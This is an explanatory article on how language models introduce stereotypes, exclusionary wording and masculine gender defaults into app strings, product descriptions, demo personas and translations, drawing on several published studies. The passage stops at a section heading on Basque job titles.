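# Bias and offensive content in software text written by language models

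## What user-facing strings are and how language models produce them

Most text in software comes in short pieces, such as the word on a button, the sentence that appears when a payment fails, or the line under a product's picture. Programmers call each piece a string, and a user-facing string is one that the software shows to its users. Copywriters and programmers used to write these strings by hand, and translators put them into other languages. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to predict the next word, now do much of this work. In some products, a model writes new text while the customer is using the product.

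The training text contains stereotypes, insults and unspoken assumptions about who does what, and models reproduce some of these in what they write. Whether they reach a user depends partly on the model and partly on who had the chance to read the output first.

### Strings, keys and placeholders

Developers usually keep strings apart from the program code, in a string file. An invented app for a medical clinic might have a file with three lines:

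```
book_button = "Book"
welcome     = "Hello, {name}! You have {count} new messages."
call_notice = "Your nurse will call you at {time}."
```

The name on the left is the key. The program looks up each string by its key, so a writer can change the wording without changing the code. The parts in braces are placeholders that the program fills in when it shows the text, so a patient called Priya sees "Hello, Priya! You have 3 new messages." File names and notation vary. On Android, Google's system for phones, the file is usually called strings.xml, and Google's documentation page *String resources* has almost the same greeting, with the codes %1$s and %2$d where the clinic's file has {name} and {count}.

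Each language gets its own copy of the file, with the same keys but translated text. According to Google's *Localize your app*, a guide to localization (adapting a product's text and conventions to another language or region), Android loads the copy that matches the phone's language and uses the default file for any string missing from that copy. Whoever translates the file may see only the keys and sentences, without the screens where they appear. Google therefore asks developers to add a comment beside each string explaining where it appears, and to tag each placeholder with an example value. Microsoft's *Contextual Metadata* guidance also asks for an example, along with a description of the variable.

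All three clinic strings are build-time text, which is fixed before release, so someone could read the whole file before any patient does. Run-time text is created while the product is in use, so nobody can read all of it in advance. Strings with placeholders fall partly between the two. A reviewer can read "Hello, {name}!" but not every greeting it will become. This is harmless when the placeholder takes a name, but less obviously so when it takes a job title or a description of the user.

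### Four routes from a model to the screen

A model can write the original text. In Apple's developer session *Translate your app using agents in Xcode* (2026), an engineer asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit a project's files and run tools) to add a "fun label" to a sightseeing app, challenging people to discover all its landmarks. The agent builds the feature, writes the label in English and then translates it into Canadian French. The developer can read the English before release, since it is in a file and in a language they know, but they may not, and some tools make it very easy to skip that step. In *I/O 2026*, Feng (2026) described a feature of Google's app store that lets a developer click on a suggested search keyword and have Gemini, Google's family of language models, write a store page tailored to it, "ready to deploy with just one click".

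The second route is translation, where fewer people may be able to check the text. As the engineer in Apple's session points out, programmers can supervise an agent that writes code because they understand code. They lose that advantage when the agent writes in a language they don't speak. Apple advises having native speakers test the app before release. According to Apple's *Localizing your app using agents*, its programming tool Xcode also marks each agent-written translation as "Machine Translated" in the developer's editor, so a team can at least find the strings that need checking. For *LoWAgent* (2026), a set of test websites in several languages, researchers used Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 to help translate button labels, menus and messages, and native speakers then reviewed the results by hand.

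When a model generates text at run time, the user is normally the first person to read it, although the development team can read samples during testing and filter the output automatically. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that Apple's software uses an on-device model to summarize notifications, messages and emails on hundreds of millions of devices, and that Apple lets outside developers build on the model that runs on its devices. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models* describes Apple's framework as screening both what goes into the model and what comes out.

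The last route is the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. A run-time feature usually depends on a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. AppleInsider published some of Apple's in 2024. One included an instruction not to hallucinate, and another, for a feature that makes albums from people's photos, prohibited religious, political, violent, sexual and sad content. Developers can have a model draft such instructions, as well as the suggested prompts that users can tap in a product. Either way, the prompt is build-time text that the team can read in full, but reading it doesn't show them what a model will write in response.

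### Google Play's automatic translation, step by step

Google Play, Google's app store, provides a working example of the translation route. Developers manage their apps there through a website called Play Console. Slator's *Google Play Store Machine Translation* reports that Google opened an early-access programme for machine translation in the console in 2023. Feng (2025), in *New tools and programs to accelerate your success on Google Play*, announced the Gemini version for app strings as a free service on 30 October 2025. Google's help page *Translate and localize your app*, as it stood in late August 2026, describes the procedure.

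1. The developer chooses the target languages and uploads an app bundle, the package that holds the program and its string files, to a draft release.
2. Gemini translates the strings in the bundle's strings.xml, and Play builds the translations into the bundle.
3. These translations override any that the app already had in the chosen languages. A developer who paid a translator for a French version has to leave French unselected to keep it.
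4. The developer may preview the app in an emulator, a simulated phone inside the console, and may edit any translation in a table that lists each string by its key. Unticking a string keeps it out of translation in every language.
5. The developer turns the service on and acknowledges a message. From then on, every new bundle uploaded to a draft release gets its translations automatically. Edits carry over, and Gemini supplies new wording only where the source text is new or has changed.

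The fourth step is the only one at which a person would read the translations, and it is optional. Google reminds developers to test translations as part of each release cycle, but the pipeline doesn't require anyone to review them before release. If a developer checks 300 strings in March and adds two more in June, the two new translations can be released without anyone looking at them. Feng wrote that developers "always remain in full control", which is true in the sense that they can change anything. But a developer who doesn't read Thai can check little in the Thai preview beyond whether the words fit on the button.

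Google runs a separate machine translation service for store listings (the title and descriptions on an app's store page) and for the names and descriptions of things sold inside the app. The two services are easy to confuse because the same help page covers both, but Google's warning that translations "are not reviewed or approved by humans" applies to the store-listing service. Developers using that service have to click a button marked "Review and apply", though they can apply the text without changing it. The help page lists ten languages for this service, while a Google product page from June 2026 gives the number as 29, so one of the pages is probably out of date.

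The instructions for Gemini's app strings carry no such warning. They also don't mention anyone at Google reading those strings, so the missing warning doesn't imply that someone does. When someone opens a store page that the developer never translated, Play can show an automated translation with a notice explaining what it is. Google describes no equivalent notice for strings inside the app.

### Why short strings are hard

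The clinic's first string is the single word "book", which the engineer in Apple's session also uses as an example. It can mean a thing to read or an instruction to reserve a room, and most languages need different words for the two. Apple says current models handle general translation well but still struggle with software when the context is missing. Google similarly warns that interface messages are short and depend on their context, so using its older Translate service without a fluent reviewer may cause usability problems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recommends testing its own strings by trying to translate them using only the string and its comment.

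Xcode tries to fill the gap by showing the agent where a string appears in the code and how it has been translated into other languages. This should be enough to translate "Book", but not "Your nurse will call you", because French has different words for male and female nurses and the code doesn't record the nurse's gender.

A string on a welcome screen also goes to everyone who opens the app in that language, whereas an answer in a chat window goes to one person. Google counts more than 24 billion installations of translated apps from its store, however their developers translated them. At this scale, even a low error rate can put offensive text in front of many people. An app with 500 strings in 20 languages has 10,000 translations, so if one translation in 10,000 is offensive, the app will have one on average, and every user who reaches that screen in that language will see it.

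Strings also represent the company. A reader who finds a sexist remark on a forum can blame whoever posted it, but an error message has no visible author except the business whose name is on the app. Apple lets developers describe the tone they want, since a bank and a children's game shouldn't sound alike. Google tells Android developers to be friendly, brief and consistent, but a four-word label has no room to qualify a generalisation.

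### What counts as a stereotype, an exclusion or an offence

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group, applied to a person because they belong to it. If a tutoring app greets a pupil who has a Chinese surname with "Maths will be easy for you!", the message is a stereotype even though it is a compliment. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, count positive and neutral generalisations as stereotypes, along with hostile ones, and they name the "model minority" myth as a case of stereotyping by glorification. A check for negative language alone would not flag the greeting.

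Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed, rather than by denying someone a job, loan or service. For example, a staff-scheduling app might come with sample data in which every manager is called James and every cleaner María. The sample data doesn't change any real worker's shifts, but it suggests which groups belong in which jobs. Corvi and colleagues describe the harm as entrenching social hierarchies, meaning arrangements that give some groups more status, power or opportunity than others.

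Their framework borrows from speech act theory, which separates the words of an utterance from what the speaker does with them and from what happens as a result. In "Can you pass the salt?", the speaker uses the words to make a request, and the listener may then pass the salt. On this view, stereotyping is something a text does, and the harm is among its results. The distinction matters to product teams because a reviewer can judge from a string file whether a line generalises about a group, but not how it affects readers.

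Reading strings one at a time can miss bias in sample data, because no single string reveals a pattern such as forty managers all called James. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, warns that bias often becomes visible only across many outputs. Apple's style guide tells writers to vary the ethnicity and gender of example names and of the people they show at work.

An exclusionary norm is wording that treats one group as the normal case and so leaves others out. The standard example, from the DeepMind survey *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), is a model that uses "families" to mean a father, a mother and a child. An example in an interface is a school registration form with required fields for "Mother's name" and "Father's name". A child with two mothers can't complete it truthfully, even though no word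 on the form is rude. Omissions of this kind are hard to search for. Corvi and colleagues make the same point about erasure, their term for the failure to recognise that a group exists, because it often consists of something missing.

Offensive content, the most familiar category, consists of slurs, insults, sexual or threatening language, and remarks that demean people. "Wrong password again? Going senile?" would qualify, even though its writer may well have meant it as friendly banter. A translation can also contain offensive words when the source string was polite.

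### Where a model's assumptions come from

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and it learns those probabilities from its training text. If "her" follows "the nurse picked up" far more often than "his" does in that text, the model will give "her" a higher probability and tend to write it when nobody has specified the nurse's gender. Researchers can see these defaults directly. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of gendered words in fiction, uses an older type of model that fills in a hidden word and returns a ranked list of candidates with their probabilities. Weidinger and colleagues attribute bias and toxic language largely to the choice of training text, which includes harmful language and overrepresents some groups.

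A language model can fall back on a default assumption, such as that a nurse is a woman, even when the prompt plainly contradicts it. In an experiment in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model continued a wedding story that opened with "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, though a small but noticeable share did not. In one of these, the nurse became a woman named Sarah and the groom was a man named Marcus.

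A model's output reflects post-training as well as web text. After the first round of training on raw text, developers put a model through further rounds, called post-training, that teach it to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), a team at ETH Zürich had successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write stories about people described only by occupation and education. Each round of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. Women ended up over-represented relative to the American workforce, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. The study covers only one model family, and stories are much longer than button labels, but the result suggests that the defaults in a product's text could shift when its developer moves to a new model version, even if the prompt stays the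 same.

Changing the prompt may reduce bias less than developers hope. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several ways of prompting Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models, all now old, on sentences that link occupations to pronouns. Having the models reason step by step made the overall results fairer, but the direction of the bias for each occupation stayed the same under every method, with one exception: the direction for "baker" changed when the prompt for a Mistral model included a few worked examples.

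## Stereotypes in text written from scratch

A request for product text usually leaves out many details. Suppose the clinic app's developers ask a model for a sample patient for the demo screen, without specifying a name, age or job. The profile needs these details, so the model supplies them. It tends to pick whatever its training made most probable, and the developers may not notice that there was a choice to make.

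A model also has to assume something about the person it is addressing. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compared the answers five models gave when told nothing about the people involved with the answers they gave when told who those people were. The answers given without any information were most similar to those for people described as middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, average-looking and Caucasian. If the model behind a fitness app has the same default, it may tell a wheelchair user to take the stairs.

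Sellers often leave out the reason to buy a product, so a model writing sales text has to supply one. If a seller enters "jeans, boys, size 5", the model may praise either how long the jeans will last or how good they look. The input also gives a size for the garment but not for the buyer, and the model may write as if most people were the garment's size.

A "Save" button gives a model almost no details to fill in, so the risk is probably greater in longer text, such as welcome screens, product descriptions, sample profiles and testimonials. None of the studies in this section counted stereotypes in buttons, menus or error messages. Only the study of eBay listings measured model-written text that a company had shown its customers. The other studies of models used stories, invented people or test scenarios. Their percentages therefore aren't estimates for interface text, though the same kinds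 of mistake could appear in any string that describes a person.

### Product descriptions on eBay

An eBay seller can enter a title, a category and a few details such as size and condition, and have a language model write the description. Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, started with 10,000 English descriptions chosen at random from listings posted in September 2023. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, wrote all of them.

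The researchers wanted to find kinds of bias they hadn't anticipated, so they started with twenty human annotators rather than a list of forbidden words. The annotators looked for insults, stereotypes and exclusionary norms in 10,000 descriptions. Each description went to one annotator, who was told to flag anything doubtful. The annotators flagged 7,527 descriptions, but some had misunderstood the task and treated phrases like "great for any baseball fan" as excluding everyone else.

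That was far too many for a detailed review, so the team asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the same questions about one kind of bias at a time, which cut the set to 120. Four experts then commented freely on 30 descriptions each. They worked in either diversity and inclusion or red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. Most of the problems they found concerned gender, and the researchers sorted these into six categories.

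To see how common each category was, the researchers took 50,000 descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and 50,000 from July 2024 written by a model that eBay had trained further on shopping data.

| Category | Example | GPT-3.5 | eBay's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size assumptions | A size 4 dress is "a great fit for most" | 10.1% of clothing descriptions | 14.3% of clothing descriptions |
| Target group exclusion | Pajama pants "designed exclusively for men" | 8.6% of clothing, shoes and accessories | 11.4% of clothing, shoes and accessories |
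| Target group assumptions | A baby bottle "perfect for moms on-the-go" | 43 of 50,000 descriptions | 45 of 50,000 descriptions |
| Bias in advertised features | Boys' jeans are tough, girls' jeans are flattering | No rate; compared in pairs | No rate; compared in pairs |
| Product–activity associations | Men's sunglasses are for hiking, women's for errands | No rate; compared in pairs | No rate; compared in pairs |
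| Persuasion disparities | "Order now" appears more often for men's products | 27.0% for men's products, 21.5% for women's | 24.2% for men's products, 21.3% for women's |

The body-size problem arises when the model turns the size a seller entered into a promise that the garment will suit nearly everyone. One expert attributed this to the model's overly enthusiastic sales language. The promise implies that a buyer whom the garment doesn't fit isn't like "most" people. The researchers counted these cases by searching for phrases such as "all sizes" and "regular women", so they would have missed any wording that wasn't on their list. In the output of eBay's own model, the phrases were about equally common for women's clothing (14.3%) and men's (14.2%). The count didn't include remarks about the buyer's "curves", which the experts noticed only in women's listings.

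The two models made surprisingly few assumptions about who a product was for. When a product had no gender attached, each model introduced one in fewer than 0.1% of descriptions. Gendered wording was much more common when the seller's details already included a department such as "Men" or "Boys". One description of track pants used "boy" four times in a paragraph. A team could probably avoid much of this by not giving the model the department for products such as hats, where it hardly matters.

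The other large group of exclusions came from pairs like "moms and dads", which leave out non-binary people. Such pairs appeared in about 11% of both models' descriptions of baby items. They are harder to prevent by trimming the input, because the model adds them as wording meant to include everyone.

For the two categories without a rate, the researchers used a swap test, in which they generated the same text twice with one personal detail changed and compared the results. They took 50 products, changed only the gender of the department, and generated 500 descriptions for each pair. With terms such as "boy" and "women" hidden, a simple program correctly guessed the department from the remaining words more than 90% of the time. For one pair of children's jeans, "adventure" and "toughest" pointed to boys, while "silhouette" and "flattering" pointed to girls. Since the jeans were otherwise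 identical, the difference can't be due to boys and girls buying different clothes. However, the researchers chose the 50 products from listings the experts had already singled out, so the 90% figure doesn't describe eBay's whole catalogue.

The result for calls to action is weaker. GPT-3.5 used phrases like "don't miss out" 5.5 percentage points more often for men's products than for women's, but the products themselves were different, which may explain some of the gap. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure whether such phrases increase sales, so it's unclear whether having fewer of them put women's listings at a disadvantage.

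Nobody flagged any hateful or abusive language in the 10,000 descriptions. When the researchers entered offensive product titles, at most 3% of the resulting descriptions were toxic, and these mostly repeated words from the title. An ordinary profanity filter would therefore have passed almost everything in the table.

Flagging broadly and then having experts review the results helps researchers discover what to look for, but the 120 flagged descriptions don't establish a bias rate of 1.2%. At the rate measured later for GPT-3.5, the original 10,000 should have contained about 190 descriptions of clothes, shoes and accessories with phrases like "made for men", more than GPT-4o flagged for all kinds of bias combined. One of the researchers read 200 descriptions that GPT-4o had passed and none seemed biased, so the phrase lists evidently applied a stricter standard than either GPT-4o or that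 researcher. All 20 annotators were white, which may help explain why the study found so little about race.

People wrote stereotyped product text before language models were widely used for it. Pessach and Poblete (2024), in *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products*, analysed about 8.9 million Amazon products whose titles mentioned a gender or used an inclusive term such as "kids" or "unisex". The text dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so people presumably wrote most of it. Text for girls' products mentioned compassion and empathy more often, while text for boys' products more often mentioned problem solving and critical thinking. Kelly and colleagues didn't compare eBay's models with human sellers, so their study can't show whether the models' text was more stereotyped than the sellers'.

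GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model might produce quite different percentages. The categories seem likely to last longer than the percentages, because a model still has to make a product sound attractive and often still receives a gendered department along with the size.

### Sample users and demo data

Teams also need invented people for demo accounts, screenshots and page templates. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles across 41 occupations. The prompt specified only the occupation and the United States. The models filled in a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography, and the researchers compared the genders and ethnicities with American labour statistics.

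The models usually gave people in the same job the same gender. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of profiles and Gemini for 89%. That gender was not always the majority in the real workforce. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the real workforce. Adding "include more women" to the prompt could therefore move the share of women in some jobs further from the real one, depending on the model.

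The results for ethnicity are more troubling. All four models made almost all housekeepers Hispanic (99.9% with Gemini). The share of Black workers was on average about nine percentage points below the real figure, which removed them almost completely from many occupations. GPT-4 kept them mainly in a few roles such as security guard and bus driver. In the sample staff for a hotel scheduling demo, all the housekeepers could therefore be Hispanic and none of the managers Black.

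These results apply most directly to scripts that call the model once per employee. The researchers also sent every request separately, so the model had no record of the people it had already invented. Asking for forty employees in a single request might produce a more varied list, but the audit didn't test that.

The kind of person that models invent by default varies between tasks, so a team cannot rely on a single correction. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models the answers to personality questionnaires and had them invent the people who gave those answers. Those people were disproportionately young, educated, white, heterosexual and Western. In the occupational audit, by contrast, white workers fell 31 points below their real share.

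The prompt's language also matters. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, and put the same question to eight models, including GPT-5.1. The models' answers roughly matched the survey. But when asked for a film, podcast or other piece of media about someone doing the task, the models made that person a man more often than their own answers implied. The shift was clear when the prompts were in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not statistically significant when they described the same countries in English.

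A team building an Indian version of a demo therefore has to generate profiles in Hindi and count them. It can't rely on tests in English or on asking the model who usually does a job.

Names are the easiest default to spot. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked different models for fictional experts and found that each model family tended to reuse particular names. One version of Gemini produced "Aris Thorne" in 93% of cases, and a 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds. The newest Claude versions they tested used her name in 10% of cases or fewer. Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude 100 times to name a spaceship pilot in a novel and got "Kira Voss" 31 times. Brzozowski and Chung report that the same experiment produced "Marcus Chen" as the software developer in all 100 runs.

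A Chinese surname that always comes with a programming job suggests a stereotype, though a repeated name alone does not. Repeated names can also make a product look fake. Brzozowski and Chung found the same names among the satisfied customers in made-up testimonials on commercial websites. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) still found heavy repetition in several recent models. One remedy it tested cut appearances of the most common names from 30–75 to 3–13.

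Profile pictures are another problem. For *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda (2025) built 300 profiles of software engineers with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. They asked for diverse profiles, so the study doesn't show what kinds of people the models would have invented by default. For each original profile, the researchers made one copy with the gender switched and another with the name replaced by a code and the pronouns by "they". Each system then chose the best candidates for four job advertisements and drew pictures of the candidates it had chosen.

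The choices themselves don't establish much. GPT-4 picked a man for three of the four jobs when the profiles showed a gender, and a woman for three of the four when they didn't. Chance alone would often give results like these. Copilot chose whoever came first on its own shortlist.

The 80 pictures were more consistent. Most showed slim, young men with light skin, and none showed a visible disability. GPT-4's pictures for the profiles without names or genders included no women. So a team that removes gender from its demo profiles to be fair, and then generates avatars from them, may get only pictures of men.

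A safer approach is for the team to draw names, ages and genders from its own list, assign them to jobs at random, and ask the model only for the remaining text. Some indirect support comes from *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), in which simulated people's opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of their profiles. How the team describes a person may also matter. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models wrote fewer stereotypes when the prompt gave a surname than when it named the person's ethnic group, although they sometimes misread which group a surname was meant to suggest. Someone still has to read the biographies the model writes, because van der Linden and colleagues collected biographies but analysed only the structured details.

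### Local colour

Besides translation, a company may want text for a new country to feel local, with familiar names, food and places. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) examined how models write such text. Five models, all old or small by current standards, each wrote about 120,000 stories in English for children of 193 nationalities, on 125 topics such as honesty.

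The researchers first trained a program to guess the intended nationality from a story, which it did almost perfectly. They then hid the words most strongly associated with each nationality, a few at a time, until the program could do no better than chance. They had to hide only 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o Mini, and between 9% and 17% for the other models. With those words hidden, the stories for different countries also resembled one another more closely.

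The models had, in effect, filled in a template. A child "loved to play" baseball in the American version, cricket in the Indian one and hockey in the Canadian one. In a South Korean version, the school had an odd name that included "hanbok", the word for traditional Korean dress.

The same problem could easily appear in an app. Suppose a budgeting app suggests skipping one takeaway coffee a week, and the company asks a model to adapt the tip for several countries. The model might replace the coffee with a beer for Germany, a taco for Mexico and a cup of tea for Britain. The change doesn't make the advice more useful to Mexicans, and each version now contains a small cliché that wasn't in the original.

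To check whether the local words were stereotypes, Bhatt and colleagues compared them with an existing list that people had rated for offensiveness. They found matches for 61 countries in GPT-4o Mini's stories. On average, the matching words were neutral or harmless for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, most of them in Africa and West Asia.

The finding about the 19 countries rests on very little text. Even for Australia, which had the highest share, fewer than 2% of the local words were on the list. The ten highest offensiveness scores, led by Tunisia and Syria, are all multiples of one third, as they would be if three people had rated a single word. A country's average may therefore depend on one or two words. The comparison also ignored context, and a word from the list can appear in an innocent sentence. The evidence that models rely on a small set of national symbols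 is much stronger than the evidence about which countries they describe offensively.

The habit of reusing a template makes build-time text easier to check. If a team puts all the country versions of a string side by side, most of the wording will be the same, so a reviewer from each country can concentrate on the few words that differ.

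## How translation assigns a gender to people in interface text

A translation can give the reader a gender that the original text doesn't specify, even when nobody asks for one. Many apps show the question "Are you sure you want to log out?" The usual Spanish version begins "¿Está seguro…?" for a man and "¿Está segura…?" for a woman. The English word "sure" doesn't indicate gender, so the translator has to choose one of the two endings.

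Spanish has grammatical gender, which means that every noun is masculine or feminine, and articles, adjectives and some other words change to match it. For objects, the gender is just part of the vocabulary, as with "mesa" (table), which is feminine. For people, the form normally follows the person's own gender. Languages differ in how much they mark gender, as Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti explain in *ConGA* (2026). Finnish and Hungarian have no grammatical gender, English shows gender mainly in its pronouns, and Romance and Slavic languages mark it on many kinds of word. Polish marks it even on verbs. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design* gives the example "I vacuumed", which is "odkurzyłem" when a man says it and "odkurzyłam" when a woman does.

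The log-out question picks up its gender in four steps.

1. The string file doesn't record the reader's gender, and it couldn't, because everyone who logs out sees the same string.
2. The model writes the Spanish piece by piece. After "¿Está" it needs an adjective, and the adjective has to end in -o or -a.
3. The model usually writes the likelier ending.
4. The localization tool saves the result as the Spanish string. If the model chose "seguro", every woman who logs out in Spanish reads a question worded for a man.

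The more likely ending is usually the masculine one. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, attribute this to masculine forms being more common in training text and often shorter when models split words into pieces. Using masculine forms for a person whose gender the source text doesn't give is called the masculine default, and it appeared in software long before language models. Jimeno (2018) reported to Microsoft that the Spanish Mail app in Windows addressed only men when it asked "¿Está seguro de que desea descartar este borrador?" as someone discarded a draft. Jimeno thought the problem was common across Windows in Spanish and suggested "¿Seguro que…?", which has the same form for everyone.

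### Guessing a gender and ignoring one

"Are you sure" doesn't indicate the user's gender, so the model has to guess. A different mistake occurs when the English does indicate gender and the translation doesn't reflect it. If a taxi app displays "Your driver is here. She is waiting outside," a Spanish translation that uses the masculine "conductor" instead of the feminine "conductora" is wrong. Better reading of the source would fix the taxi message but not the log-out question.

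Rescigno and her co-authors studied how Italian translations of English sentences from TED talks assign gender to people. They used mBART, an older system built for tasks such as translation, and TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation. An annotator marked each person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then recorded the gender used for that person in the Italian. TowerInstruct made 215 of the ambiguous people masculine and 35 feminine, while mBART made 221 masculine and 29 feminine. Where the English did show a gender, TowerInstruct got it wrong 8 times and mBART 27 times. In all but two of these cases, the translation made a woman masculine.

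Rescigno and colleagues find bias in the overall imbalance between masculine and feminine translations. They don't count a single guess as an error, since "contento" and "contenta" are both acceptable Italian for "happy" when nobody knows who is speaking. Guessing is a bigger problem in interface text. A sentence in a talk has one speaker, so a guess may be right, but the log-out question is shown to both men and women, and either ending will be wrong for some of them. Guesses can also be inconsistent within a sentence. In translating "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct made the same person feminine for "dry" and masculine for "nice".

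Models ignore a clue much more often when it takes some working out. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested three older translation systems on WinoMT, a set of artificial English sentences that each mention two people and a pronoun. One sentence reads "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", and a second replaces "she" with "he". A system got credit only if its Italian translations made the librarian a woman in the first sentence and a man in the second. Under this score, called Minimal Pair Accuracy, a system that makes every librarian a woman gets no credit for translating the first sentence correctly.

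The three systems matched the person's gender to the pronoun for 6%, 30% and 38% of pairs. Most of these successes involved jobs associated with women, so the systems would translate a librarian as a man when the pronoun called for it, but they seldom translated someone in a stereotypically male job as a woman. Few buttons contain two people and a pronoun, so the TED figures are probably a better guide to short strings. However, a notification such as "The doctor told the nurse that he is running late" could produce the kind of error found with WinoMT.

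### Prior Bias

Minimal Pair Accuracy doesn't reveal what a model writes when there is no clue at all. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, added a measure for this, which they call Prior Bias. They rewrote the WinoMT sentences with "they" in place of "he" and "she", translated them into Italian, and recorded the gender of the job title:

Masculine Prior Bias = masculine titles ÷ (masculine titles + feminine titles)

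Titles whose gender the software couldn't detect don't count. A model with no preference would score 50%.

The tests covered three decoder-only models of the same size and structure. Most chatbots use this design, in which a single network reads the request and continues it with an answer. Llama 2 is a general model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

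| Model | Masculine Prior Bias | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Correct when the clue is "he" | Correct when the clue is "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 13.1% | 80.8% | 23.3% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 12.3% | 78.4% | 22.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 36.7% | 72.9% | 52.0% |

Adding more translation text made almost no difference, but instruction tuning cut the masculine default by about ten points and more than doubled accuracy for women. Accuracy for men fell, so part of the gain came from using feminine forms more often. The rest seems to come from interpreting the source text more accurately, because Minimal Pair Accuracy roughly tripled, and a model can't raise that score just by favouring feminine forms.

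The researchers also looked at attention, the weight a model gives to earlier words as it writes the next one. The weight on "she" had already risen in TowerBase, before the translations improved. The extra translation text seems to have taught the model to attend to the pronoun, and instruction tuning seems to have taught it to use the pronoun when translating, though attention weights are weak evidence about causes.

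All of these results come from one small, now old model family and one language pair, and Manna and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the tuning helped. mBART still scored slightly higher than TowerInstruct on Minimal Pair Accuracy.

Even a model with a Prior Bias of exactly 50% would write "segura" in half of an app's questions and "seguro" in the other half, so men and women would both see the wrong form half the time. A team can avoid guessing only by rewording the string neutrally or storing a version for each gender.

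### Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch

Widely used translation systems also default to the masculine, and in languages other than Italian. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, translated 480 sentences that didn't indicate a gender, such as "The assistant finished the work" and "The clever assistant finished the work". They used DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and a small European model called EuroLLM. About 70% of the translations into Greek, German and Spanish were masculine. GPT-4o had the highest share, at 77%, and EuroLLM had the lowest, at 66%, partly because more of its translations were unusable.

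In Dutch, by contrast, between 60% and 75% of the translations were neutral, depending on the system, because most Dutch job titles have one form for everybody. The size of the problem therefore depends on the target language as well as the model, and a team that checks only its Dutch strings would badly underestimate how often its Spanish strings assign a gender.

The job affected the gender of the translation more than the adjective did. Jobs that mostly men do and jobs with a more even mix of men and women were translated as masculine around nine times in ten, whatever adjective the researchers added. Results varied more for jobs that mostly women do, such as receptionist and cleaner, where "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely.

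English writers often use "their" to avoid stating a gender, as in "Sam updated their profile". Hackenbuchner and her co-authors tested 30 sentences of this kind, and "their" never made neutral translations clearly more common. It made some Dutch translations worse. "The hairdresser finished the work" has a neutral Dutch version, but when the sentence said "their work", DeepL and Google Translate usually wrote "his work". In Spanish and German, the same two systems sometimes translated the singular "firefighter" as a plural. A product team that uses "their" throughout its English strings can therefore get worse translations than if it had used "the".

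The researchers then asked GPT-4o for all possible gender alternatives for the 30 plainest sentences. It gave an average of 2.4 to 3.8 versions per sentence, depending on the language.

| Language | Masculine share of single translations, four systems | Masculine share of GPT-4o's alternatives | Feminine share | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 72% | 47% | 50% | 1% |
| German | 67% | 29% | 29% | 16% |
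| Spanish | 74% | 43% | 39% | 4% |
| Dutch | Mostly neutral | 7% | 36% | 54% |

The remaining alternatives were paired forms, inclusive spellings or errors. So GPT-4o could produce the feminine forms but had mostly left them out when asked for one translation. Neutral wording remained rare in Greek and Spanish even on request. EuroLLM couldn't do the task. It tended to compliment the user's awareness of gender and then give a broken translation or none.

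Some models give both the masculine and feminine forms without being asked. In *Towards Equitable Translation*, Ngo, Li and Sakaguchi asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to translate sentences like "I am Ukrainian" into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and checked whether the answers included each correct form. GPT-4 gave the masculine in 81% of cases and the feminine in fewer than 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually gave both, with the masculine in 89% of cases and the feminine in 82%. GPT-4o also gave both in most cases, but Hackenbuchner and colleagues got mostly masculine answers from it with an almost identical request. Whether a model gives both forms evidently depends on the sentence being translated.

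Giving both the masculine and feminine translations is helpful in a chat window, but a string file has room for only one. A tool that requests a single translation of "I am Ukrainian" therefore still forces a choice of gender.

### Basque job titles

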